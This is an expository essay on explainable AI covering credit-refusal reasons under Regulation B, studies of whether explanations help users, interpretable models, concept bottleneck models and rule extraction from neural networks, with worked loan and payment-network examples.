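The American duty is older and applies to human lenders as well as automated ones. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to specific reasons, and Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to state the principal ones. A lender can't just cite its internal policy or say that the applicant's score was too low. Under the official commentary, however, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason by itself. The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

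With a scoring formula, someone has to decide which factors were the principal ones, and the commentary accepts more than one method. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. Suppose the bank's averages are as follows:

| Factor | This applicant | Average at or just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
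|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 48 | 47 | 60 |
| Missed payments | −10 | −5 | −4 |
| Years at address | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Total | 40 | 50 | 65 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant falls 6 points short on length of residence and 5 on missed payments, and her income is slightly better than theirs, so the main reason for the refusal is her length of residence. Compared with all applicants, she falls 12 points short on income, 7 on length of residence and 6 on missed payments, so the main reason is her income. The formula and the decision are the same in both letters, but each method compares her with a different group, and she won't know which one the bank used.

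Dividing a score among its inputs is much harder when the inputs interact, as they do in neural networks. Even in the simple case where they don't, a notice can comply with the law and still be a poor guide to what the applicant should do. If she reads "income", she might look for a better-paid job when correcting one wrong entry in her record would have been enough.

### Whether explanations help

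Randy Teach and Edward Shortliffe surveyed physicians about computer consultation systems, and reported in 1981 that they rated the ability to explain its advice as the most important feature of such a system. A questionnaire can't establish whether explanations would improve doctors' decisions.

Richard Ye and Paul Johnson tested how explanations affect users' beliefs in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (1995). Twenty practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system and received three types of explanation: a trace of the steps, a justification, and an account of the system's strategy. Explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the conclusions, and justifications had the largest effect. This supports Clancey's view that a trace leaves out something people need. But twenty auditors is a small sample, and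 greater acceptance is an improvement only if the advice is good. A persuasive justification might have increased their acceptance of a wrong conclusion just as much.

*Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) combined the results of 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system is and how much people trust it. According to the paper, explanations don't always increase trust. Nor should they, because people who understand an unreliable system ought to trust it less.

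Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues separated several of these effects in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), a series of experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The researchers varied whether the model had two inputs or eight, and whether participants could see its internal numbers. The model's predictions were the same in each case, so any difference in behaviour came from what participants could see.

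Participants who saw the simple model with its numbers displayed were best at predicting what it would do, but they did not follow its advice more closely. When the model made a large mistake on an unusual apartment, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see the numbers were less able to notice and correct it. The researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded them. A bank that wants its loan officers to catch a formula's mistakes should therefore test whether they can, since officers who can predict the formula may still miss them.

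*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) compared a dashboard of explanations with a chat in which users could ask questions about the explanations. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI.) The chat improved users' understanding and raised their trust more than the dashboard did, but users of both relied on the system too much. People who trusted the system more were better at switching to its answer when they were wrong and it was right, but worse at keeping their own correct answer when the system was wrong.

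The broadest recent evidence on decisions comes from *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 27 articles. People given AI advice with an explanation performed better than people given no help (4,589 participants), but only slightly better than people given the advice alone (7,706 participants). Most of the benefit over no help therefore probably came from the advice. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true effect of explanations may be smaller still.

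Haag also found no significant difference between types of explanation. Scores for each input, similar past cases, and descriptions of what would have changed the result had similar effects on average. He mentions an experiment by Bauer and colleagues in which explanations led people to weigh the available information wrongly and perform worse.

These results may be weak because participants in many experiments have little chance to learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) discusses a meta-analysis of 74 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, who found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The paper argues that researchers should test whether people learn from working with a system, and how feedback and explanations affect that learning. A loan officer who later finds out which borrowers repaid could discover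 when the formula's reasons are good ones, unlike a participant who sees a few dozen cases and never learns the outcomes.

All these studies tested whether explanations help people who use a system. Haag included only tasks in which participants choose among given options, so his results don't apply to the refused applicant. An explanation succeeds for her if it exposes the wrong entry in her record, since she doesn't need to predict house prices or outperform the formula. A small average effect on users' accuracy isn't a reason to withhold one from her.

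### Whether people do any better

People often give wrong reasons for their own decisions. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40 percent of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12 percent the pair on the far left. Nobody gave the position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no access to the process behind a choice and infer a likely reason instead. These reasons are plausible, but even the correct ones may be correct by luck.

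John Zerilli and colleagues use evidence of this kind in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) to argue that critics hold machines to an unrealistic standard. We accept a judge's or a doctor's stated reasons without asking for an account of their neurons, so it seems unfair to reject a program because nobody can describe its inner workings. Dobbs and Saunders, who wanted the same explanations from programs as from human experts, also quote a stricter view from Forsyth, which Zerilli and colleagues would presumably call a double standard. Forsyth considered a method unsatisfactory if nobody can explain it to a person, "even if it performs better than a human expert".

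Psychologists have disputed how far the evidence goes. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that many of the effects Nisbett and Wilson relied on appear only when researchers compare groups of people. A shopper who chose once could not see that shoppers in general prefer the right-hand side. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people report accurately on what they are attending to while they work, and err mainly when asked later about things they never attended to. By this account, a loan officer who thinks aloud while reading a file reports his thinking much more accurately than the shoppers did, though he may still miss an influence such as the applicant's accent.

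Other replies accept that people misreport their reasons but deny that machines should be held to the same lenient standard. A loan officer's mistaken belief about people who move house affects only the applications he handles, whereas a mistake in the bank's formula affects every applicant. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued in 2022 that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people.

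Machines can also meet some demands that people can't. The officer can only guess whether he would have approved the applicant's loan without the missed payment. If a formula made the decision, the bank can run it again with that one number changed and give her an exact answer.

American credit law applies much the same standard to human lenders and scoring formulas. The commentary on Regulation B requires the stated reasons for a decision to relate to the factors that the person actually reviewed or the formula actually scored. Nisbett and Wilson's findings suggest that human lenders will sometimes break this rule without knowing it. That is a good reason to check the officer's reasons against his past decisions, but it doesn't excuse a company that sends a customer a good score after a bad one lost her the contract.

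## Why a complete record of the arithmetic is not an explanation

A company with nothing to hide could respond to a customer's question by handing over every number its system had computed. If the system were a rule-based program like MYCIN, the record would go a long way towards explaining the decision, because its steps would be rules in words. If the system were a neural network, the record would be just as faithful and would explain almost nothing. The argument for this has four premises:

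1. Anyone with full access to a network can read every weight and every activation.
2. An explanation must use terms that the person asking understands, and must be short enough to follow.
3. The numbers in a network do not come labelled with such terms.
4. Nothing guarantees that a network has a description that is both short and accurate.

Together they imply that full access to a network does not by itself give anyone an explanation, though one may still exist. The payment network has an excellent explanation, but somebody had to discover that it flags payments with exactly one document.

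### Access to the numbers

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers can record every weight, activation and training step of a neural network. Few sciences can measure their subject so thoroughly. They conclude that the main obstacle to a theory of neural networks is "not opacity, but complexity".

Commercial models are opaque to most people who deal with them partly because companies keep the weights secret. Jenna Burrell argued in 2016 that people call algorithms opaque for three different reasons. A company may keep its algorithm secret, the public may lack the training to read code, or an algorithm that learns from large amounts of data may work in a way that does not match human reasoning. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) uses "black box" both for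 models that are too complicated to understand and for models that a company keeps secret. One of her examples is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its documentation suggests that people could understand the model if the company published it.

So the premise is false for most customers but true for the developers, and publication would make it true for everyone. Even then, the arithmetic would not match human reasoning. Moonshot AI has published the weights of Kimi K2, about a trillion numbers that anyone with enough disk space can download, but downloading them does not reveal why the model chose a particular word.

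### Terms a person can follow

One objection to the second premise is that an explanation can be correct even if nobody can follow it. Mathematicians accept the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map, although the 1976 proof relied on a computer to check far more cases than anyone would want to check by hand. Perhaps people should accept the complete record of a network's arithmetic in the same way.

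The computer's work established that the theorem is true, but some mathematicians still complained that it did not show them why. Similarly, a record of a network's arithmetic establishes only that the network produced a certain output. A clerk who asks about a flagged payment already accepts that the network flagged it and wants to know what about the payment led it to do so.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, considers whether science may have to relax the requirement that people can understand an explanation. Relaxing it may be reasonable for a scientist who wants reliable predictions, but it would defeat the purpose of an explanation facility, which is to answer a person's questions. It also would not satisfy the European court that ruled out handing over a complex formula.

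### Numbers without labels

The first section reads h₂ in the payment network as detecting that both documents are there. One could also say that h₂ counts the documents beyond the first. Both readings fit all four cases equally well, but the network contains only ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and neither reading is part of it.

A reader cannot even tell from the numbers that the network is about documents. An electrician could use the same three formulas to describe a staircase lamp with two switches, where x₁ is 1 if the top switch is up, x₂ is 1 if the bottom switch is up, and the lamp is on when exactly one of them is up. An output of 1 would then mean that the lamp is on instead of that a payment is suspicious, although every weight is the same.

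Nor does the size of an activation have a fixed meaning. Multiply the weights and bias of h₂ by ten, and divide its output weight by ten:

h₂ = ReLU(10x₁ + 10x₂ − 10)

y = h₁ − 0.2h₂

The output for every input is unchanged, but h₂ is now 10 for a payment with both documents. Anyone who read h₂ as a count of excess documents would wrongly conclude that the payment had ten too many.

Nguyen contrasts this with other sciences, whose basic terms have well-defined properties, such as the mass of an electron or the formula of a molecule. Older machine learning methods also worked with attributes that people had defined. Neural networks learn their own attributes, and it is often unclear whether to look for the cause of a behaviour in single units, in several layers together, in the training procedure or in the data.

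Researchers have, however, found recognisable concepts inside networks. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Schut and colleagues, who extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. This is good evidence that some of what a network learns can be put into human terms. But the researchers had to discover those terms, and such discoveries can be wrong. De Santis and colleagues treat the name they give to part of a network as only a hypothesis about what it does. Identifying concepts is even harder if networks store several of them in the same units, as many researchers suspect.

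### The same behaviour from different steps

A network's behaviour is not enough to identify the mechanism behind its unlabelled numbers. The second payment network from the first section, y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), gives the same four outputs as the first, but it compares the documents instead of counting them. Nguyen describes the same problem in large systems, where several plausible explanations may fit the same behaviour and researchers often propose them only afterwards.

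The difference could matter if the department bought a scanner that gives a confidence score between 0 and 1 for whether each document is on file. Suppose the scans for one payment are blurred, and both documents score 0.5. In the original network, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, so the output is 1 and the payment goes to review. In the second network, both differences are zero, so the output is 0 and the payment passes.

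A clerk who had tested both networks on every yes-or-no case would have had no warning of this, but someone who had read the formulas could have predicted it. The arithmetic is therefore valuable evidence about the mechanism, though it is not an explanation on its own.

### Whether a short description exists

The fourth premise is easy to prove for decisions in general. The table of cases for thirty yes-or-no inputs has 1.07 billion rows, and each row can contain "review" or "pass". The number of different tables is therefore 2 to the power of 1.07 billion, which has about 323 million digits. With 100 different characters to choose from, the number of possible descriptions of up to 1,000 characters has only about 2,000 digits. Each description can specify only one table, so almost every table lacks a description that short.

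However, trained networks do not compute tables picked at random. A network with thirty inputs that fits in a small file is an exception, because its weights describe the table in much less space than the table takes up. Simon and colleagues are optimistic for a related reason. They argue that the complexity of neural networks hides regularities, such as the laws that relate a model's final error to its size and the amount of training data, and that a scientific theory is emerging from these regularities.

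That theory would mostly describe broad statistics of how networks learn. Simon and colleagues say it should not try to describe everything, because a theory that did would be as little use as a map the size of the world. So it might predict how often a model of a given size makes mistakes without explaining why a model refused a particular loan. Nguyen thinks some networks may have no short description that people can understand. Nobody has shown which view is right for large language models. The argument assumes only that a short, understandable description is not guaranteed to exist, so its conclusion is modest.

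Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) object more directly in *Foundations of Interpretable Models* that any function is interpretable in principle. They define interpretability by comparing two routes to an answer. In one, the model computes its output and a translation puts that output into human terms. In the other, the translation puts the inputs into human terms and a person works out the answer. The model is interpretable for that person if both routes always give the same answer.

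For a payment with an invoice but no order, the payment network computes 1, which translates as "review". The inputs translate as "no order, one invoice", and a clerk who knows that payments with exactly one document need review makes the same decision from them. The clerk's decision also matches the network's translated output in the other three cases, so the network is interpretable for this clerk. The second network is interpretable for the same clerk too, so the definition covers what a network does but not how it does it.

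The objection has less force than it seems, because the translation and the person's rule can be as complicated as the model. Checking them also takes a lot of computation. Barbiero and colleagues give the example of a 10-by-10-pixel image in which each pixel is black or white. There are 2¹⁰⁰ such images, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years. They propose finding a much smaller set of concepts that keeps everything relevant to the task. Ten yes-or-no concepts would leave 1,024 cases to check. But the fourth premise leaves open whether such concepts exist for a given task.

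### Size

Size is one reason neural networks are hard to explain, and people often cite it. But small networks can be hard to explain too, and big models are sometimes fairly easy.

A language model performs about two operations per weight for each token, a multiplication and an addition. A dense model uses all its weights for every token, so one with 32 billion weights performs about 64 billion operations per token. A person doing one operation per second without stopping would need about 2,000 years to check a single token.

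Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and weights in a reasonable time. He calls it decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. He also describes algorithmic transparency, which concerns the training method, for instance whether one can prove that it always reaches the same solution. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still applies these distinctions to current models, and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

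Suppose the bank replaces its three-term loan formula with one that has 10,000 terms. Each term is a named fact about the applicant multiplied by a weight, and the score is the sum. At ten seconds per term, the loan officer would need about 28 hours to calculate one score. The formula fails Lipton's test of simulatability, and a compact neural network could be more transparent. Lipton concludes that linearity alone does not make a model interpretable.

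The bank can still answer the applicant's most important question, which is how much the missed payment counted against her. It looks up one weight, and the answer is the same whatever the other 9,999 facts are. Nobody has to simulate the whole model to do this, so simulatability is too strict a test for some purposes.

The formula does better on decomposability because every term has a name, but readers can misinterpret even a correctly named term. Lipton gives the example of a model that predicts who will catch flu. The weight on vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes facts such as old age or a weak immune system. People at high risk may be more likely to get vaccinated, so without those facts the vaccine can appear to make flu more likely. It would be wrong to read that weight as the effect of the vaccine. With 10,000 overlapping facts about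 an applicant, the bank should expect many such weights.

A large model can also make decisions that are easy to follow one at a time. A decision tree 20 yes-or-no questions deep can have over a million end points, but each case follows a single path of 20 questions. Lipton therefore suggests measuring simulatability both by the size of the model and by the work needed for one prediction. A dense network is hard to simulate by both measures because every prediction uses all the weights.

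### Interaction

The payment network is tiny, but it poses a difficulty that the 10,000-term formula does not. Adding an invoice raises the output from 0 to 1 if no order is on file, but lowers it from 1 to 0 if one is. Because the invoice's effect depends on the order, no single weight can represent it.

A ReLU network handles this by being linear in pieces. With the scanner's inputs, the payment network gives y = x₁ + x₂ when x₁ + x₂ is at most 1, and y = 2 − x₁ − x₂ when it is greater. Within each piece, the network is as easy to explain as the loan formula, but larger networks can have an enormous number of pieces.

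Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1, and two hidden units that together compute

t(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − ½)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0, which makes two pieces. If the output goes into a second copy of the same two units, the result rises and falls twice, in four pieces. Each further copy doubles the number of pieces. Twenty copies have 40 hidden units and produce 2²⁰ pieces, more than a million. A network with all 40 units in a single layer could produce at most 41 pieces.

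Matus Telgarsky used such constructions to show what depth adds to a network, and Guido Montúfar and colleagues proved in 2014 that the maximum number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of layers. These results describe what carefully chosen weights can do. Boris Hanin and David Rolnick found in 2019 that ordinary networks have far fewer pieces. They proved that with random starting weights, the average number of pieces along a straight line through the inputs grows only in proportion to the number of units. In their experiments, the number of pieces stayed far below the maximum after training.

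That makes a small network easier to explain. But Hanin and Rolnick also showed that, in networks with random weights, the average distance from an input to the edge of its piece shrinks as the number of units grows. In a network with millions of units, an explanation that is exact for one input may therefore stop being exact after a very small change to that input. Many language models use smooth curves instead of the ReLU, so they have no exact pieces, but the effect of one word still depends on the others.

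Interaction need not prevent an explanation if the steps have labels. MYCIN's rules were full of interactions, since a rule with three conditions does nothing when only two of them hold. A doctor could still follow it because each condition was a medical statement. Comparing the models by all three difficulties makes this clearer:

| Model | Time to work through one decision by hand | Does an input's effect depend on the others? | Do the steps have labels? |
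|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | Minutes | Yes | Yes |
| Loan formula with 10,000 terms | About 28 hours | No | Yes |
| Payment network | Under a minute | Yes | No |
| Dense language model with 32 billion weights | About 2,000 years per token | Yes | No |

For the same reason, Burrell's third kind of opacity covers more than size. One of her examples is a spam filter that gives each word a weight. A person recognises the familiar scam email by its story, in which a stranger needs help moving a fortune abroad. The filter adds up the weights of ordinary words, so it can catch the email without any step that corresponds to the story.

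### Explanations that must be wrong

One response is to build a second, simpler model that imitates the network and present it as the explanation. Rudin objects that such explanations "must be wrong". If the simple model matched the network completely, nobody would need the network, and any mismatch makes the explanation wrong for some inputs. A simple model that agrees with the network in 90 percent of cases is wrong in the other 10 percent, and a person looking at one case cannot tell whether it is one of those.

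The payment network supports her argument, even though it looks like a counterexample. The rule about exactly one document is simpler than the network and correct in every case, so the department could delete the network and use the rule. Her argument is weaker against explanations of single decisions. The explanation "With an order on file, this payment would have passed" is simple and exactly right, but it could not replace the network because it covers only one payment.

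Rudin adds that a simple model can match the original's predictions and still misdescribe how it makes them. Suppose a program predicts new arrests using only age and criminal history. In the data sets Rudin studied, both are correlated with race, so an imitation that used race instead could be fairly accurate, yet wrongly report that the program predicted an arrest because the person is black. Rudin believes that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it imitated COMPAS with a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS also depended on race. She does not claim to know that COMPAS ignores race, only that the imitation could not show whether it does.

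Her alternative is to use a model that people can read in the first place. An algorithm called CORELS produced this one from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida:

- IF the person is male and aged 18 to 20, THEN predict an arrest within two years.
- OTHERWISE, IF the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, THEN predict an arrest.
- OTHERWISE, IF the person has more than three prior offences, THEN predict an arrest.
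- OTHERWISE, predict no arrest.

It looks like the work of an expert, but CORELS found it by searching for the list of rules that minimises

share of cases predicted wrongly + λ × number of rules

With λ set to 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. According to Rudin, these three rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. They are also easier to apply correctly. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

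The rules have the same gap as MYCIN's, since they do not explain why a man of 20 is a greater risk than a man of 24. But defendants and judges can see exactly which facts counted, and that the seriousness of the current crime was not one of them.

Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain important decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a stricter version, in which anyone using a black box would have to prove that no interpretable model comes close to its accuracy. Such a proof would be extremely difficult, so according to the paper, organisations would rarely be able to use black boxes for these decisions. Rudin also suggests a milder duty to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

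Rudin's evidence for readable models is strongest when the data are tables of meaningful facts, such as age and number of offences. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 percent on the same data. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data, and this improved the predictions more than the choice of algorithm did. A bank that scores loans has similar data and should try a readable model first. The case is much weaker for language, since nobody has written a list of rules that can translate or answer questions as well as a large language model. Lipton warns against giving up accuracy in medicine merely to win doctors' trust, though Rudin would reply that using a readable model often doesn't reduce accuracy.

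### Forcing a network to use named concepts

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh et al., 2020) introduced a compromise for images, where a list of rules about single pixels would be useless. A neural network first predicts a set of concepts that people have chosen, and a second step makes the decision from those predictions alone. Koh and colleagues tested this on identifying bird species, with concepts such as wing colour, and on grading arthritis, with concepts such as bone spurs.

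In the accounts department, a network might predict two concepts from the scanned papers, "order on file" and "invoice on file". The second step would then flag any payment with exactly one of them. If the network misses a faint order, the clerk can see the mistake, correct that concept and run the second step again. Ordinary networks do not allow this correction because they have no labelled step.

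The design supplies the labels that are missing according to the third premise, but it does not ensure that they are true. The network usually predicts each concept as a number between 0 and 1, and the decimals can carry other information, a problem researchers call information leakage. Suppose the network learns to give "invoice on file" a score of 0.98 for familiar suppliers and 0.92 for new ones. Both scores mean yes. If the second step learns to flag anything below 0.95, it will flag payments to new suppliers, while the explanation on the screen will show only that both documents are on file.

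The risk of a hidden code depends on how the two steps are trained. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes a joint method and an independent method. In the joint method, both steps learn together, and the second receives the predicted probabilities. In the independent method, the second step learns from the true concept values. When these values are 0 or 1, the second step can't learn a code hidden in the decimals.

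The evidence of leakage is troubling. De Santis and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Yan and colleagues, who replaced the concepts with random words and got similar accuracy. If a model identifies birds about as well with random words as with real concepts, its accuracy is no evidence that it uses the concepts as people understand them. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that the parts of the input that the concept predictions depended on did not correspond to anything meaningful. Its methods for identifying those parts are open to doubt, so the random-word result is stronger evidence.

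A list of concepts can also be too short. *Concept frustration* (2026) notes that a bottleneck model may be less accurate than a black box when the task depends heavily on concepts missing from its list. An expert who chooses the concepts in advance can't know which ones would have been useful to the network.

De Santis and colleagues therefore take the concepts from a network that has already learned the task. Their work, which MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* reported in March 2026, proceeds in four steps:

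1. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features, finds candidate concepts inside the original network.
2. The language model GPT-4.1 looks at ten images that strongly activate each candidate and ten that do not, and gives the candidate a name. It may not use the name of a class, since "barn swallow" would be a poor reason for identifying a barn swallow.
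3. GPT-4.1 marks whether each concept is present in up to about 1,000 images.
4. A new layer learns to predict the concepts from these marks, and a simple linear step learns to make the decision from the new layer's predictions.

An autoencoder feature may respond to something other than its name suggests, so the researchers did not use the features directly. They trained a new layer on images marked by GPT-4.1, which at least ties each concept to what GPT-4.1 detects in the pictures. To limit leakage, they also allow only five concepts per prediction, which leaves less room for a hidden code and keeps the explanation short.

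MIT News reports that the method was more accurate than other bottleneck models on tasks such as identifying birds and skin lesions. De Santis told MIT News that black-box models still outperform it, and the team has not fully solved the leakage problem. The method also replaces the original network with a new model, so the explanations describe the new model's decisions and not those of the network the concepts came from.

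Even without leakage, the concepts in a bottleneck model explain its output but not how it detected the concepts themselves. A doctor can learn that the model identified melanoma because it detected "clustered brown dots". If she asks why it detected them in this picture, the answer is again a long series of multiplications and additions.

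## Extracting rules and sufficient reasons from a network

Concept bottlenecks and lists of readable rules explain decisions by replacing the network with another model. Rule extraction keeps the trained network and derives IF-THEN rules from its weights or behaviour. MYCIN's explanation facility could print rules because people had written them, but with extracted rules, someone also has to show that the network follows them.

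### Rules from the weights of one unit

Stephen Gallant's *Connectionist Expert Systems* (1988) describes MACIE, an early program that used a neural network as the knowledge base of an expert system. Each input could be +1 for true, −1 for false or 0 for unknown. MACIE asked the user for missing facts until it could reach a conclusion, and could print an IF-THEN rule to support that conclusion.

Take a unit with four inputs and weights of 6, 4, −3 and 2, which is true when its weighted sum is positive. If all four inputs are +1, the sum is 9. To explain this result, MACIE looks for a few inputs that settle it by themselves. The first input contributes 6, but the others could lower the sum by as much as 4 + 3 + 2 = 9, so it isn't enough. The first two contribute 10, and the other two can subtract at most 5. The sum is therefore at least 5 whatever the last two inputs are, which gives a rule:

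IF input 1 is true AND input 2 is true, THEN the unit is true.

The rule holds for every combination of inputs to the unit. The same calculation let MACIE stop asking questions early, because once the first two inputs are known to be true, the others can't change the result.

Three more rules complete the description of this unit. It is true if inputs 1 and 4 are true (8 against 7), if input 1 is true and input 3 is false (9 against 6), or if inputs 2 and 4 are true and input 3 is false (9 against 6).

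In a network with hidden layers, a rule for the output may refer to a hidden unit, and the user can then ask for the rule behind that unit. This worked in Gallant's medical demonstration because the network had units between the symptoms and the treatments that were named for invented diseases. In most networks, hidden units have no such names.

Other researchers copied the commands of expert systems more directly. Pau and Götzsche's *Explanation facility for neural networks* (1992) offered HOW, WHY and TRACE facilities for most kinds of network. Their program calculated an "explanation degree" through the layers and used a grammar for the input nodes to compose the text of the explanation.

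Levey, in *Neural network having expert system functionality*, a patent for the company HNC, objects that an earlier hybrid system relied on three-valued units, which backpropagation cannot train. Levey's method works on ordinary networks. Given the known inputs, it calculates the lowest and highest value each unit could have, layer by layer. If the bounds on the output leave only one possible decision, Levey calls that decision a "conclusion". The program then treats the known inputs as unknown one after another, starting with the least important, until the conclusion no longer holds. The inputs the conclusion still needs are the "minimal premises".

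Levey demonstrates this on a loan network with 13 inputs and three hidden units. One rule guarantees approval for anyone with six particular input values, whatever the other seven are. The explanation for a real applicant in the test data was much longer. The program had eleven facts about this person and needed ten of them to guarantee the approval.

Some of those ten may have been unnecessary, because bounds of this kind can be wider than the real range of values. In the payment network, if both documents are unknown, h₁ is between 0 and 2 and h₂ is between 0 and 1. The bounds then allow h₁ − 2h₂ to be anything from −2 to 2, although the real output is always 0 or 1, because the calculation doesn't account for both hidden units depending on the same two documents. A rule proved from such bounds is never false, but some true rules can't be proved this way. Levey's guarantee also assumes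 a range for each numerical input, such as the lowest to the highest value in the data, so it doesn't cover applicants with values outside that range.

### When one unit needs 184,756 rules

Suppose a unit sends a supplier's file to review when at least 10 of 20 equally weighted warning signs are present. Any single review can be explained fairly briefly by listing ten signs that were present. But a complete description of the unit in ordinary IF-THEN rules needs a separate rule for each of the 184,756 possible groups of ten signs. None of these rules is redundant, because a file with exactly the ten signs in one rule matches no other rule.

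M-of-N rules remove the problem because a single rule of the form "IF at least M of these N conditions hold, THEN ..." describes the whole unit. *Explanation from Neural Networks* (Corbett-Clark, 1998), in a review of the field, describes a method that Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik developed to extract such rules. The method groups similar weights, replaces each group with its average, removes groups that make little difference, and adjusts the thresholds.

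For example, a unit with inputs of 0 or 1 might fire when 6.1x₁ + 5.9x₂ + 6x₃ + 0.2x₄ is greater than 10. The method gives the first three inputs a weight of 6 and drops the fourth, leaving the rule "IF at least two of inputs 1 to 3 are on, THEN fire", which matches the unit's behaviour exactly. With a threshold of 12, however, inputs 2 and 3 alone would give 11.9 and not fire the unit, while adding the fourth would give 12.1 and fire it, so a rule without the fourth input would sometimes be wrong. Corbett-Clark objects that the method changes the network without measuring how much its behaviour changes.

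In 1995, Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle proposed a classification of these methods that many researchers adopted. Decompositional methods derive rules for each unit and combine them, as in the examples so far. Pedagogical methods learn rules from the network's outputs for many inputs, without examining its units. Eclectic methods mix the two approaches.

The best-known pedagogical method is TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Shavlik published in 1996. It builds a decision tree that imitates the network. Ordinary tree-building programs run short of data because few training examples reach the lower branches. TREPAN generates more examples that would reach the same branch, runs them through the network to classify them, and uses the results to choose the next test, which can have the M-of-N form. Because it needs only the network's outputs, it also works on other kinds of model.

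### How closely the rules matched

Extracted rules should agree with the network, which is different from being accurate. A network and a set of rules that each classify 90 percent of cases correctly can still disagree on up to 20 percent. On the four problems in Craven and Shavlik's paper, TREPAN's trees agreed with their networks on roughly 86 to 96 percent of test cases. That is good for a tree a person can read, but Rudin's objection to imitation models still applies to the cases where the tree and the network disagree.

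Many other studies reported accuracy instead. According to Corbett-Clark, Rudy Setiono extracted 16 rules that were as accurate as a network for recognising boundaries in DNA, and 8 that were nearly as accurate as a network for classifying sonar echoes. Setiono first pruned the networks, from 1,220 weights to 16 and from 186 to 15. Much of the simplification therefore happened before the extraction, and the rules describe the pruned networks.

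Sebastian Thrun insisted on rules that the network provably obeys. One of his networks took five numbers describing the position of a robot arm and determined whether the arm's tip was above the table. Ten rules covered 30.2 percent of the space within the arm's reach, and Corbett-Clark reports that it took 10,000 rules to cover 84.4 percent.

The shape of the rules helps explain these figures. A rule such as "IF x₁ is below 0.5 AND x₂ is below 0.5" covers a rectangle, but a network's boundaries can slope. Suppose a unit fires when the scanner's two confidence scores, each between 0 and 1, add up to less than 1, so that the region where it fires is a triangle. The largest rectangle that fits inside covers half of the triangle and leaves two smaller triangles. Adding the largest rectangle that fits in each of those brings the total to 3 rules and 75 percent, and the next round brings it to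 7 rules and 87.5 percent. No finite number of rectangles fills the whole triangle, although the description "the scores add up to less than 1" is short and exact. Rectangles approximate the region much less well when there are five inputs and the boundaries are curved.

### Sufficient reasons

Later researchers stopped trying to describe the whole network and sought only a guaranteed rule about one decision. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, imagine a journal that uses a program to reject papers. The editor might write that the program rejected a paper because it has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points. These two features are a sufficient reason, a set of input values that guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are.

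Formally, let f be a model with n inputs, and let x be the input to explain. A set S of input positions is a sufficient reason for f(x) if

f(x_S ; z_rest) = f(x) for every possible z,

where the inputs in S keep their values from x and the rest take their values from z. Each way of filling in the rest is called a completion. Gallant's rule about inputs 1 and 2 expresses a sufficient reason in this sense.

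The whole input is always a sufficient reason, but an uninformative one, so researchers look for small sets. For the payment network at (1, 1), where both documents are on file and the payment passes, there are four sets to try:

- The empty set fails, because some payments go to review.
- The order alone fails, because an order without an invoice goes to review.
- The invoice alone fails, because an invoice without an order goes to review.
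- The order and the invoice together succeed, because there is nothing left to vary.

The only sufficient reason is therefore the entire input. The same is true of the other three payments, since changing either document always changes the decision. A clerk who asks for a sufficient reason just gets the payment's details back. The rule about exactly one document is much more helpful, but it isn't a list of input values, so it doesn't count as a sufficient reason. The second payment network has the same sufficient reasons as the first, because sufficient reasons depend only on a network's outputs.

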